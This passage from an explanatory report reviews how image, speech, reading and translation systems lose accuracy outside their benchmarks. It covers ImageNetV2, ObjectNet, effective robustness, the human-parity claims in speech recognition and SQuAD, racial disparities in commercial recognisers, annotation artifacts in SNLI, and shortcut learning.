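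Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose that half of the Flickr candidates are clear photographs, which 90% of all workers would select, and half are unclear ones, which 60% would select. Suppose also that nine in ten ImageNet photographs are clear, because a vote has already removed many unclear ones. Among photographs that got exactly eight votes out of ten, about 62% would be clear in the Flickr pool and about 94% in ImageNet. Matching the two sets by votes would therefore replace some clear photographs with unclear ones without changing the vote counts.

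Engstrom and colleagues put this into a formula. In a simplified version of the problem, the copy is a mixture of photographs like ImageNet's and photographs like the unfiltered candidates, and the share of the unfiltered kind is

(α + β) / (n + α + β)

where n is the number of votes and α and β describe how selection frequencies vary among the candidates. With α and β both set to 2, ten votes leave 29% of the copy unfiltered, and 40 votes leave 9%. The error shrinks as the votes increase but never quite disappears.

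Engstrom and colleagues then collected 40 new votes on every photograph in ImageNetV2 and on a sample of the originals, using workers who were better paid and required to have a good record. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the originals and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. ImageNetV2 had therefore looked slightly clearer than ImageNet only because its makers had used the same votes to choose the photographs and to check them. The raw data from the first study also supported this explanation. When Engstrom and colleagues redid the matching with five votes per photograph instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

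Engstrom and colleagues gave more weight to the clearer photographs in ImageNetV2 so that its new selection frequencies matched ImageNet's. This reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Each frequency was still a noisy estimate based on forty votes, so they tried two corrections. One estimated the error from how the result changed when a worker was left out, and gave a drop of 4.6 points. The other modeled the true selection frequencies directly and gave a drop of 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

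On the last estimate, about 8 of the 11.7 points came from a difference in selection frequency that the original study had missed. Even the remaining 3.6 may be too high. Some workers click more readily than others, which adds noise that the correction ignores. Two groups of workers, several years apart, also approved ImageNet's photographs, while only one group approved those in the copy. The correction also lowers the slope of the line, from 1.13 in this study's measurements to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. It is no longer clear that better networks gain more than a point on new photographs for each point on old ones, but there is still no sign that they gain less.

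The correction is only partly reassuring for somebody who wants to use one of these networks. The networks cope fairly well with new photographs that are as easy to agree on as ImageNet's. They do much worse on photographs with lower selection frequencies, and the photographs people take for their own use are not screened for agreement. A lower selection frequency also does not mean that people cannot name the object. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNetV2.

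### Household objects at assigned angles

ImageNetV2 still consisted of pictures collected from Flickr and selected by vote. Barbu and colleagues avoided both steps by paying people to take new photographs. Nearly 6,000 Mechanical Turk workers photographed household objects with their own phones.

The app described an object in a few words but showed no picture, which might have influenced the worker's choice of chair, for example. It then randomly assigned one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. An animated box on the phone's screen turned to the required position, and the worker lined up the object with it. A chair might therefore have to be photographed lying on its back in a bathroom.

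The workers sent in 95,824 photographs, and Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000 of them, in 313 categories. Many of the discarded photographs broke the rules. In 23% of the photographs, for example, workers who did not have the object had photographed a picture of one on a screen. The checkers were told to reject a photograph only if it clearly broke a rule, so that the set would keep objects that people found hard to recognise, which ImageNet's vote tended to remove.

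ObjectNet shares 113 categories with ImageNet. On these, six well-known networks published between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The newer networks did better on both sets, but a large gap remained.

Barbu and colleagues deliberately made the objects easy to see. They are mostly in the centre of the picture, and other things seldom cover them. People in a pilot study named about 95% of the objects. This makes it hard to blame the drop on poor photography, and suggests that the unusual positions, angles and rooms caused it.

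The drop of 40 to 45 points measures how far the networks relied on seeing objects in their usual position and surroundings. It does not estimate how often a network will be wrong on ordinary snapshots, because the workers followed instructions on how to photograph each object, and random rotation made upside-down teapots far more common than they are in real kitchens. ObjectNet also leaves out anything outdoors, alive, fixed to a wall, dangerous or too heavy to move. The drop for a particular user depends on how often their photographs show objects in unusual positions or surroundings.

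### Cropping to the object

In *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, Borji (2021) objected that the comparison was also unfair because ImageNet photographs typically show one object from close up, while many ObjectNet photographs show a room with several objects in it. Only the object that the worker was asked to photograph counts as a correct answer, so a network that answers "table" for a photograph of a banana on a table is marked wrong even though it has recognised the table correctly.

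Borji drew a box around the named object in each of the 18,574 photographs from the 113 shared categories and gave the networks only what was inside. This recovered 10 to 15 percentage points of accuracy compared with the figures Barbu and colleagues had published. Because their code was not yet available, he also ran the whole and cropped photographs through his own code, where cropping raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points. This gain was larger partly because his scores on whole photographs were lower than the published ones, possibly because he had not averaged over several altered copies of each picture. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%.

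Even so, much of the gap remained. Borji calculated that if cropping added as much as 30 points to the best published result, ObjectNet scores would still be at least 15 points below ImageNet scores. He concluded that ObjectNet really is much harder.

It is less certain that clutter explains the accuracy recovered by cropping. Barbu and colleagues describe many of the backgrounds as not particularly cluttered, and Borji (2020) admitted in *ObjectNet Dataset*, an earlier version of his paper, that he had not counted the objects in either collection. Cropping also makes the object fill more of the picture, which could improve accuracy by itself. In either case, the cropped score measures how well a network does after a person has found the object and drawn a box around it. Someone who points a phone at a worktop gets accuracy closer to the uncropped score.

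While drawing the boxes, Borji found many photographs that he thought were hard for people too. Some objects were in dim light or half covered by the hand holding them. He could identify a pet food container only by reading the text on it. Other photographs were mislabeled, and some categories, such as bath towels and dishcloths, were easy to confuse. The photographs on which a network was confidently wrong also tended to look hard to him. If such cases are common, part of the drop comes from photographs that are hard for people too or have the wrong label.

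However, he called this inspection "somewhat anecdotal" and gave no count of hard or mislabelled photographs. The pilot result of 95% suggests that such photographs are a small minority, although the pilot participants could name anything they saw in the whole scene, which is easier than identifying one cropped object. Neither study tested people and networks on the same task, so it is unknown how much of the last 15 points a person would also lose.

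### Effective robustness

By 2020 developers had proposed many ways of making networks more robust, meaning less likely to lose accuracy on unfamiliar photographs. Most supported their claims with a higher score on some difficult test set. Taori and colleagues pointed out that a network can score higher on such a set without being more robust. For example, one network might fall from 80% on the benchmark to 75% on a new set, while another falls from 90% to 76%. The second scores higher on the new set only because it started higher, and it lost 14 points while the first lost 5.

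Comparing the drops is not quite right either, because better networks usually have smaller ones. Recht and colleagues show why with a simple model, which they offer as an illustration and not as the true explanation. Every photograph has a difficulty and every network a skill, and the chance of a right answer depends on the skill minus the difficulty. If the difficulties follow a bell curve, a network's accuracy on a test set is

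Φ((skill − average difficulty) / √(spread² + 1))

where the spread is the standard deviation of the difficulties and Φ turns a position on the standard bell curve into the share of the curve that lies below it. Undoing Φ puts the accuracies on a new scale, and on that scale the results from any two test sets fall on a straight line.

If two sets differ only in average difficulty, every network moves down this scale by the same distance, but the loss in percentage points depends on the network's starting accuracy. With a move of 0.35, a network at 60% falls to 46%, one at 80% falls to 69%, and one at 95% falls only to 90%. The best network loses least because it had few photographs near the border between right and wrong, not because it is more robust.

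Taori and colleagues therefore compare each network with others of the same benchmark accuracy. They take the networks that developers trained on ImageNet in the standard way, plot their accuracy on the new set against their accuracy on the benchmark, and fit a line. The line gives an expected score on the new set for any benchmark score. Then

effective robustness = accuracy on the new set − accuracy expected from the benchmark score

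ResNet-152, a standard network, scored 78.3% on ImageNet and 67.0% on ImageNetV2. The straight line fitted by Recht and colleagues predicts a score of 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7% on ImageNetV2, so the network's effective robustness is 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. Every other network of its accuracy also lost more than 11 points.

A straight line through the raw percentages becomes unreliable at high accuracies. It gives even a perfect network an expected score of 90.8%, a drop of 9.2 points, so any sufficiently accurate network would appear robust. Taori and colleagues fit their line after converting each accuracy p to ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale towards 0% and 100% much as undoing Φ does. Their most accurate example is NoisyStudent, which was also trained on 300 million images from a private Google collection. The converted line gives it an expected drop of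 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, and the actual drop was 7.5, so its effective robustness is 1.1 points. The line through the raw percentages would have given at least 1.7.

### Which changes to training helped

Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks on seven sets of unaltered pictures, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and frames from videos. They describe 78 of the networks as standard, 86 as intended to be more robust, and 30 as trained on much more data. Their breakdown leaves out the other ten.

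Most of the 86 attempts at robustness made little or no difference on these sets after accounting for benchmark accuracy. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several of the sets, and not reliably. The best results among accurate networks were gains of 2.1 points after training on 11,000 ImageNet categories and 1.5 points after training on a billion Instagram pictures. Another network, trained on the same 300 million Google images as NoisyStudent, scored 0.2 points below the accuracy predicted from its benchmark score.

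Many of the 86 networks had been trained on artificially altered images, in the hope that training with blur, noise or deliberate attacks would also help on real photographs. Several did become much better at handling the alterations. But a network's effective robustness to artificial corruption was only weakly correlated with its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24), and for deliberate attacks the correlation was about zero. Adding noise to clean photographs is therefore a poor substitute for collecting different ones. Drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of objects were a partial exception, since one method based on altered images scored 11.2 points above the line on them.

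A network can also have high effective robustness and still be a bad choice. On one set of difficult video frames, networks trained to resist attacks scored an average of 6.7 points higher than predicted from their accuracy on ordinary images. But the training had lowered that accuracy so much that, among networks of one common design, those trained to resist attacks scored 8.5 points lower on the video frames than those without this training. Taori and colleagues call this second comparison relative robustness, and they recommend a method only if it improves both effective and relative robustness.

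The line depends on how the new set was built. ImageNet-A, another of the seven sets, contains only photographs that one network, ResNet-50, had got wrong. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Among more accurate networks, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A, so the gap narrowed quickly. Selecting one network's failures produces a test that is hard mainly for that network and weaker ones. Accuracy initially dropped less on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, but it also improved more slowly.

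Taori and colleagues also tested whether the amount of training data alone mattered. They trained networks on a half, a quarter and so on down to a thirty-second of ImageNet. Accuracy fell with each cut, but the networks stayed on the same line relating ImageNet scores to ImageNetV2 scores. Doubling the number of ImageNet photographs therefore raised the ImageNetV2 score only as much as the higher ImageNet score would suggest. Varying the number of categories gave the same result. These experiments never went beyond the size of ImageNet, so they could not rule out a benefit at much larger scales. Most of the networks that scored above the line had learned from additional sources. Their gains were still small in 2020, but the following year CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the web, scored much further above the line.

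## Claims of human-level speech recognition and reading, 2016–2021

In 2016 Microsoft reported that its speech recogniser made no more errors on telephone conversations than professional transcribers did. In January 2018 Microsoft and the Chinese company Alibaba made similar claims about a reading test. Each claim compared a machine's benchmark score with people's score on the same items, so it depended on who those people were and how carefully they worked. Each claim also applied only to inputs like those in the benchmark. Newer systems have since replaced the ones tested.

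### Microsoft's parity claim

Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, used recordings that NIST had chosen for a test in 2000. One part contains Switchboard calls between strangers, and the other contains CallHome calls between friends and relatives. Each part has a little over 21,000 words.

Researchers had long quoted Lippmann's 4% as the human error rate for such calls. Xiong and colleagues pointed out that this figure came from a personal communication, and measured the rate themselves. Microsoft already paid a transcription company to process dozens of hours of audio a week. One person typed each transcript and a second listened to the audio and corrected it. One week the researchers added the NIST recordings to the work list without comment. The transcribers heard the same short segments as the machine, each with only one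 side of the conversation, which kept the voices apart but also removed the context.

The human transcribers had a word error rate of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, while Microsoft's system had 5.8% and 11.0%. On Switchboard, the system made about 20 fewer errors in 21,000 words. In a follow-up paper, *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), team members Stolcke and Droppo found no statistically significant difference on either part.

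The system combined the outputs of several neural networks because no single network matched the transcribers. The lowest error rates for a single network were 6.4% on Switchboard and 12.2% on CallHome. The networks were trained on about 2,000 hours of telephone conversation, nearly all of it between strangers on assigned topics, as in Switchboard. Few speech recognisers in everyday use have training data that matches their users' speech so closely.

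### IBM's reply

Researchers at IBM thought a 5.9% error rate was rather high for people. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), Saon, Kurata and colleagues had Appen, a company that supplies transcripts and other data for machine learning, transcribe the same recordings again. Three people with good records on earlier projects each transcribed everything, and a fourth checked their work. The first pass alone took 12 to 14 times the length of the recordings.

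| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's three transcribers, after checking | 5.1–5.6% | 6.8–7.8% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

On Switchboard, IBM's system performed within the range of the three transcribers, though not as well as the best of them. On CallHome, it did much worse than all three. Saon and colleagues concluded that parity with humans was attainable on Switchboard but far off on CallHome.

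IBM took the best transcriber's 5.1% and 6.8% as the human error rates. Choosing the person who did best on the test slightly understates human error, but it cannot explain the disagreement with Microsoft over CallHome, where even the weakest of the three transcribers had a WER of 8.7% before any checking.

Short words that the transcribers left out account for much of that disagreement. In the CallHome recordings, Microsoft's transcribers omitted "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, while IBM's best transcriber omitted them 20 and 18 times. Xiong and colleagues suggest that professionals under time pressure may prefer to leave out words they are unsure of. IBM's transcribers worked more slowly, and according to Stolcke and Droppo they could also hear the whole conversation.

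The two human scores therefore measure different things. A company deciding whether to replace its transcription service should compare the machine with Microsoft's transcribers, who were doing their normal work. IBM's figures are closer to what a careful listener can recover from the recordings. Stolcke and Droppo note that more effort, such as letting transcribers confer, would no doubt lower the human error rate further.

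### Harder calls or unfamiliar ones

Whether CallHome exposed a weakness in the systems also depends on which transcribers they are compared with. IBM's system made 4.8 more errors per 100 words on CallHome than on Switchboard, while IBM's best transcriber made 1.7 more. By that standard, about a third of the system's extra errors came from calls that are harder for anyone, and the rest from weaker recognition. Microsoft's transcribers, however, made 5.4 more errors per 100 words on CallHome than on Switchboard, a slightly larger increase than that of Microsoft's system, so this comparison shows no weakness in the system. IBM's figures are the better guide because they depend less on words that transcribers left out in haste, although access to the whole conversation may have helped IBM's transcribers.

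Saon and colleagues blamed the machine's larger drop on its training data, since only 15 of the nearly 2,000 hours of audio came from CallHome. They also noticed that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appeared in the training recordings, some in as many as eight conversations. The networks might have learned those voices, which would have inflated the Switchboard scores.

Stolcke and Droppo checked this with the four remaining speakers. Microsoft's system had an average WER of 7.5% on them and 5.9% on the familiar ones. The human transcribers, who had not trained on anybody's voice, had 7.7% and 6.0%, so the four unfamiliar speakers were harder for people to understand too. Without the human scores, the system's higher error rate on unfamiliar speakers would have looked like evidence of memorisation, though four people are too few to settle the matter.

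People and the machine also tended to struggle with the same speakers. The correlation between their error rates was 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome, where 1 would mean the rates rose and fell exactly together. Both made most of their errors on short, common words. The main difference was that the machine often wrote "uh-huh" for "uh", which people seldom did. People say "uh-huh" to tell the other person to go on, while "uh" usually means that the speaker has not finished. At a speech-processing conference, Stolcke and Droppo showed visitors pairs of faulty transcripts and asked which one a person had written. The visitors were right in 188 of 353 cases, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing.

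### One design, five training sets

The parity studies did not establish how much a recogniser's accuracy depended on training with the right kind of speech. In a 2020 paper on automatic speech recognition (ASR), *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR*, Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues at Facebook trained the same neural network design separately on five collections, then tested each version on all five. They also trained a joint version on all the collections together. The table gives most of the results, obtained without a language model, which would have steered the output towards likely word sequences.

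| Trained on | TED talks | Common Voice | LibriSpeech, clean half | Switchboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED talks (452 hours) | 7.9% | 36.7% | 12.4% | 23.6% |
| Common Voice (693 hours) | 47.0% | 15.4% | 36.3% | 46.9% |
| LibriSpeech (960 hours) | 13.0% | 29.9% | 2.7% | 27.6% |
| Telephone calls (2,300 hours) | 12.4% | 50.7% | 14.4% | 6.9% |
| All five collections | 5.7% | 13.2% | 2.5% | 5.8% |

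(Common Voice consists of volunteers reading sentences into their own devices. The fifth collection, read articles from the Wall Street Journal, has only about 80 hours of training audio, and the network trained on it did badly almost everywhere else.)

The network trained on LibriSpeech had a word error rate of 2.7% on audiobooks and 27.6% on Switchboard. The same design trained on telephone calls had an error rate of 6.9% on Switchboard. The test recordings were the same, so their difficulty cannot explain the 20.7-point improvement. The remaining difference between 6.9% and 2.7% may be because calls are harder to transcribe, as human scores on other collections also suggest.

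Exposure to conversation explains only part of the improvement. The calls provided more than twice as many hours of training data as the audiobooks, and telephone lines remove the higher frequencies, so the calls differed from the audiobooks in sound as well as speaking style. SRI's paired test of 1995 is better evidence about speaking style alone, because it kept the speakers, words and telephone channel the same. Wording also contributed to the gap. Adding a language model cut the LibriSpeech network's error rate on Switchboard from 27.6% to 20.0%, which was still about three times that of the network trained on calls.

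Read speech was not always easier to recognise than conversation, because difficulty depends partly on a recogniser's training data. The network trained on phone calls made about twice as many errors on carefully read audiobooks (14.4%) as on Switchboard (6.9%).

The joint network matched or beat the specialist on every test. Grother's more varied training set, which kept the number of writers the same, had doubled the error on tidy digits. The joint network instead trained on all the recordings that the specialists had used, so it gained variety without losing any audiobooks or calls.

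Likhomanenko and colleagues also tried the networks on public videos from social media, which they had sorted into clean, noisy and extreme sets. Nobody had made these recordings as test material for a recogniser. Again without a language model, the error rates were:

| Trained on | Clean videos | Noisy videos | Extreme videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 28.5% | 37.6% | 50.3% |
| All five public collections | 16.0% | 22.4% | 32.9% |
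| 5,000 hours of similar videos | 14.6% | 19.1% | 27.9% |

On the extreme videos, the LibriSpeech network made about 22 more errors per 100 words than the network trained on 5,000 hours of videos, a difference that reflects its training. The video-trained network still made about 28 errors per 100 words, which suggests that the recordings themselves are hard, though no listeners transcribed them for comparison. With one hour of videos, the joint network reached error rates of 28.3% on the extreme set and 14.0% on the clean one, about the same as the network trained on 5,000 hours.

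Scores on the cleanest test sets did little to predict scores on the videos. Likhomanenko and colleagues looked for the combination of test sets that best predicted the video scores. Their analysis gave no weight to the clean half of LibriSpeech or to the Wall Street Journal articles, and TED talks were the best predictor. Because the analysis covered only six networks, they recommended a larger study before anyone relied on the result. *ASR in German* (2022) extended this kind of testing to six German recognisers and thirteen test sets, and found that some recognisers produced repetitive nonsense when the audio was unlike their training data.

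### Commercial recognisers on customer calls

Businesses usually buy a speech recogniser instead of training one. In *WER we are and WER we think we are*, Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues (2020) tested three leading commercial products on 2.2 hours of speech from 50 real call-centre conversations. In these calls, customers and staff discussed travel bookings, finance, insurance and telecoms. Two professionals made the reference transcripts. For comparison, the researchers also ran the products on the NIST recordings that Microsoft and IBM had used.

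| | Switchboard | CallHome | Call-centre conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product 1 | 11.6% | 17.7% | 17.9% |
| Product 2 | 11.5% | 18.6% | 19.2% |
| Product 3 | 10.2% | 15.9% | 16.5% |
| Best published research result | about 5% | about 9% | – |

Szymański and colleagues argued that the low error rates in research papers had given a false impression that speech recognition was nearly solved. But the customer calls explain only part of the difference between the research systems' WER of 5% and the products' 16.5–19.2%. The products already averaged about 11% on Switchboard, so roughly 6 of the 13 points are the difference between the research systems and the products on the same recordings. The other 7 are the difference between the products' results on Switchboard and on the customer calls.

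The researchers give two likely reasons for the 6-point difference. Research systems usually receive recordings already cut into stretches of speech, whereas the products received five-minute chunks and had to detect the speech themselves. Research teams can also fit the language model to the benchmark, while a product has to serve many kinds of customer. Buyers face both disadvantages too, so the products' scores are more useful for estimating accuracy in service.

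The cause of the other 7 points is less clear. Error rates on customer calls were close to those on CallHome, where people also talk about their own affairs. The rates on customer calls ranged from about 14–17% in one group of insurance calls to 21–22% in bookings, perhaps because bookings contain more dates, prices, places and company names. Nobody measured a human error rate on these calls, and a person may also fail to understand a caller who mumbles a hotel's name. The result is therefore good evidence that the products made many errors on real calls, but it does little to explain why. Other researchers cannot investigate the cause, because legal restrictions kept Szymański and colleagues from naming the products or releasing the recordings.

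### Identical phrases from Black and white speakers

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews that linguists had recorded with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. Many of the Black speakers used, to some extent, African American Vernacular English, a variety with its own pronunciation and grammar. The researchers took 2,141 extracts from each group, matched for length and for the speaker's age and gender.

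The five products had an average WER of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's product had the lowest WER for both groups (27% and 15%), and Apple's had the highest (45% and 23%). The average was highest for Black men, at 41%. If a WER above 50% makes a transcript unusable, the products failed on 23% of the extracts from Black speakers and 1.6% of those from white speakers.

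Koenecke and colleagues tested whether these averages differed because the groups used different words. They first estimated each product's vocabulary from the words in its transcripts, and found that it contained 98% to 99% of the words each group said. They then measured how predictable the wording was to publicly available language models, since they could not access the companies' own. The models predicted some features of African American Vernacular English poorly. For example, "he a pastor" was much less predictable than "he's a pastor". Overall, though, the Black speakers' wording was slightly easier to predict, partly because they used fewer different words.

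The researchers then compared 206 pairs of identical phrases, each five to eight words long, that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both happened to say.

| | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

The error rate for Black speakers was still about twice as high on average when the words were the same, so the difference has to come from the sound. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the products had probably learned from too few recordings of Black speakers, but this is an inference because the companies' training data was not public.

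Region and recording equipment may account for some of the gap in error rates between Black and white speakers. The white speakers all came from California and the Black speakers from the eastern United States, and the interviews in Princeville, North Carolina, were recorded on cassette. Two findings make these differences less likely to be the main explanation. In a sample of 150 extracts, the error rate rose with the number of features of African American Vernacular English per word. In Rochester, New York, where the Black speakers used few such features, the median WER was 20%, close to the 15% and 18% at the two Californian sites.

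There is no separate human error rate for these interviews, because the human transcripts served as the answer key. The transcribers marked some speech as unintelligible in 16% of the extracts from Black speakers and 11% of those from white speakers, so the recordings may have been slightly harder for people as well. Removing these extracts left the results nearly unchanged. Of the speech retests, this one provides the best evidence that systems were worse at recognizing speech that people could understand, because it kept the words the same and left out most of what human listeners had found unclear.

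The difference persisted in later products. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) compared speech recognisers on conversations between nurses and patients at home. All four systems, including OpenAI's Whisper, did significantly worse for Black patients than for white patients, according to *Beyond Time Saved*, a commentary on automatic note-taking in nursing.

### The SQuAD reading test

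The reading claim concerned SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which Stanford researchers released in 2016. They paid workers to read paragraphs from Wikipedia and write questions that each paragraph answered. A system receives a paragraph and a question and has to pick out the words in the paragraph that answer the question. The dataset has more than 100,000 questions.

SQuAD has two scores. Exact match is the share of answers that agree word for word with one of the workers' answers, ignoring details such as punctuation. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. The benchmark's makers calculated the human scores by treating one worker's answer as the attempt and the other workers' answers as the key. In January 2018 systems from Alibaba and Microsoft narrowly passed the human score for exact match:

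| | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Alibaba | 82.4% | 88.6% |
| Microsoft | 82.7% | 88.5% |

Both systems still scored below humans on F1. A person who answers "the spring of 1912" where the others chose "1912" loses the exact match despite having understood the paragraph. The human exact-match score of 82.3% therefore measures how often people mark the same words, and a system can learn which words the workers tend to mark from tens of thousands of examples.

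The questions also differed from the ones people ask for their own purposes. The workers could see the paragraph, so they knew that it contained the answer and could borrow its wording. People looking for information usually don't know whether a text contains the answer and can't borrow its wording.

### Guessing the answer from half the input

SNLI, a related benchmark, gave clearer evidence that workers' habits can raise a score. It tests natural language inference, in which a system reads a premise and a second sentence, the hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. To build SNLI, researchers gave workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

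In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier using only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in the hypothesis, without the premise. The task should be impossible without the premise, and guessing would be right about a third of the time. The classifier was right on about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MultiNLI, a similar benchmark with more varied texts.

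It succeeded because workers told to write a false sentence often do so in the quickest way. One premise in SNLI describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For the contradiction, the worker wrote that she was not taking money for any of her sticks. For the neutral sentence, which might or might not be true, the worker wrote that she was selling them to help provide for her family. So "not" hints at a contradiction, and an added purpose hints at a neutral sentence. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the main cues for contradiction in a model that sees only the hypothesis. That model's average confidence was 0.84 on contradictions and about 0.6 on the other two answers.

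These cues are shortcuts in the sense of the first section. They come from the instructions to the workers, and there is no reason to expect them in sentences written for some other purpose. Gururangan and colleagues also scored more sophisticated models separately on the examples that their simple classifier got wrong. Accuracy was much lower on those examples than on the full test, so the high overall score did not prove that the models were reading the sentences. The drop does not prove that the models used the same cues, since examples without an easy cue may also be harder to reason about.

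*HypoNLI* (2020) notes that asking workers for more varied wording, or filtering out easy examples, makes a benchmark slower and more expensive to build. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that having LLMs write the hypotheses instead of workers does not remove these biases.

### New passages and altered questions

In 2020 John Miller and colleagues made new test sets for SQuAD, as Recht and colleagues had done for ImageNet. Their paper, *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, describes four sets made in much the same way as the original, each from a different source: other Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews.

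Results on the new Wikipedia questions showed no sign that years of competition had fitted the systems to the old test set. The systems' average F1 score dropped by 3.8 points on the newspaper questions, 14.0 on the Reddit questions and 17.4 on the Amazon questions. People who answered the same questions showed little or no drop.

This makes the result easier to interpret than those of most speech retests. If Reddit posts and product reviews had been harder to understand, or their answer keys worse, the human score should have fallen too, so most of the drop must come from the systems. The drop was smallest on edited newspaper prose and largest on the Reddit posts and product reviews. However, paid workers still wrote the questions, so the experiment does not measure how well the systems would have handled questions from people who didn't know the answer.

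In *NoiseQA* (2021), Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues kept the passages from a SQuAD-based test but changed the questions to imitate three ways a question might reach a system. A person might type it with mistakes, a recogniser might transcribe it from speech, or a program might translate it into English. The researchers made both artificial versions and versions with human typing, voices or translations. All three routes lowered accuracy, even for strong systems of the time.

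Some of that loss comes from damage to the question. If a recogniser turns a surname into an ordinary word, the question may no longer contain enough information for anyone to answer it. But people can easily read "goverment" as "government", so a wrong answer caused by that misspelling is the system's failure. The drop in accuracy on altered questions can include both kinds of error, and separating them requires having people answer the altered questions too. These questions also began as benchmark items, so they show the effects of typing and speaking but not of the vaguer phrasing people may use for their own questions.

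### Real and artificial spelling mistakes

Translation systems also had trouble with misspellings. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested systems that read text letter by letter, which might have been expected to cope with odd spellings. The test sentences came from transcripts of talks in German, French and Czech, with English translations. To add natural errors, the researchers replaced correct words with misspellings that people had made, for example in Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays. They also made artificial errors by scrambling letters or replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard.

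Both artificial and natural errors badly damaged the translations, even when people could still read the sentences easily, which again suggests that the systems recognize words less well than people do. Training on artificial errors helped with errors of the same type but did little for natural ones. People make different mistakes, such as spelling a word as it sounds or dropping a doubled letter, from a program that shuffles letters at random.

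*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports a more favourable result with a different mixture of artificial errors, which included inserted and deleted letters. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many word sequences it shares with a human one. When the German sentences contained as many natural misspellings as possible, the system scored 12.5 BLEU after ordinary training and 23.3 after training on the mixture, recovering about half of the points lost to the misspellings. In Czech, the training recovered about a fifth. It changed scores on clean text by less than one point in either direction.

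The same training had no significant effect on MTNT, a collection of comments from Reddit. The earlier tests had put misspellings into otherwise tidy sentences from prepared talks, so practice with wrong letters could help. Reddit comments also contain slang, abbreviations and loose grammar, none of which a program imitates by deleting or swapping letters. (Typing errors in prompts to chatbots raise a similar question, which a later section takes up.)

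## How minimising error and computation loses unusual inputs, 2018–2026

Researchers who retested image, speech and reading systems mostly measured how much accuracy the systems lost, and could only infer how training had produced the weakness. Part of the cause is that developers train models to minimise average error on curated examples, which a model can do without learning what they intended. Before release, developers often also reduce the computation a model needs, then check the result with the same kind of average.

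### Shortcuts in pictures and text

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their positions instead of their shapes. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original arrangement, since the moons were smaller. Shape, size and position all predict the answer on a test set with that arrangement, so researchers cannot tell from the test score which one a network uses.

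Grass can be a similar shortcut for cows, like the water around the boats in Torralba and Efros's example. A network that relies on it fails on a cow standing on a beach. An example from text involves BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. On a test of choosing the right line of argument, the presence of the word "not" was enough to beat chance. Once researchers removed such cues from the test, BERT's accuracy fell to chance. This is better evidence of a shortcut than a low score on a harder test would be, because the arguments still made sense to a reader. (The classifiers that guessed SNLI answers from half of the input relied on similar cues.)

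Minimising average error does not favour the intended rule over a shortcut. Suppose 95% of the cow photographs in a collection show grass and none of the other photographs do. A network that detects grass already identifies 95% of the cows, so learning what a cow looks like can correct only its errors on the other 5%. Geirhos and colleagues add that a network trained with the usual loss formula tends to stop learning once it has found a simple feature that works, and that standard training methods favour simple rules anyway. More photographs from the same source would show grass just as often, so the shortcut would remain about as useful.

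### Equal benchmark scores, different mistakes

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that networks trained in the same way often make different mistakes. The training data alone therefore doesn't determine which shortcuts a network learns. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that score about equally well on test data from the training source. Details such as the random seed then determine which of these models the developer gets. The seed is a number that determines the random choices made during training, including the starting values of the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

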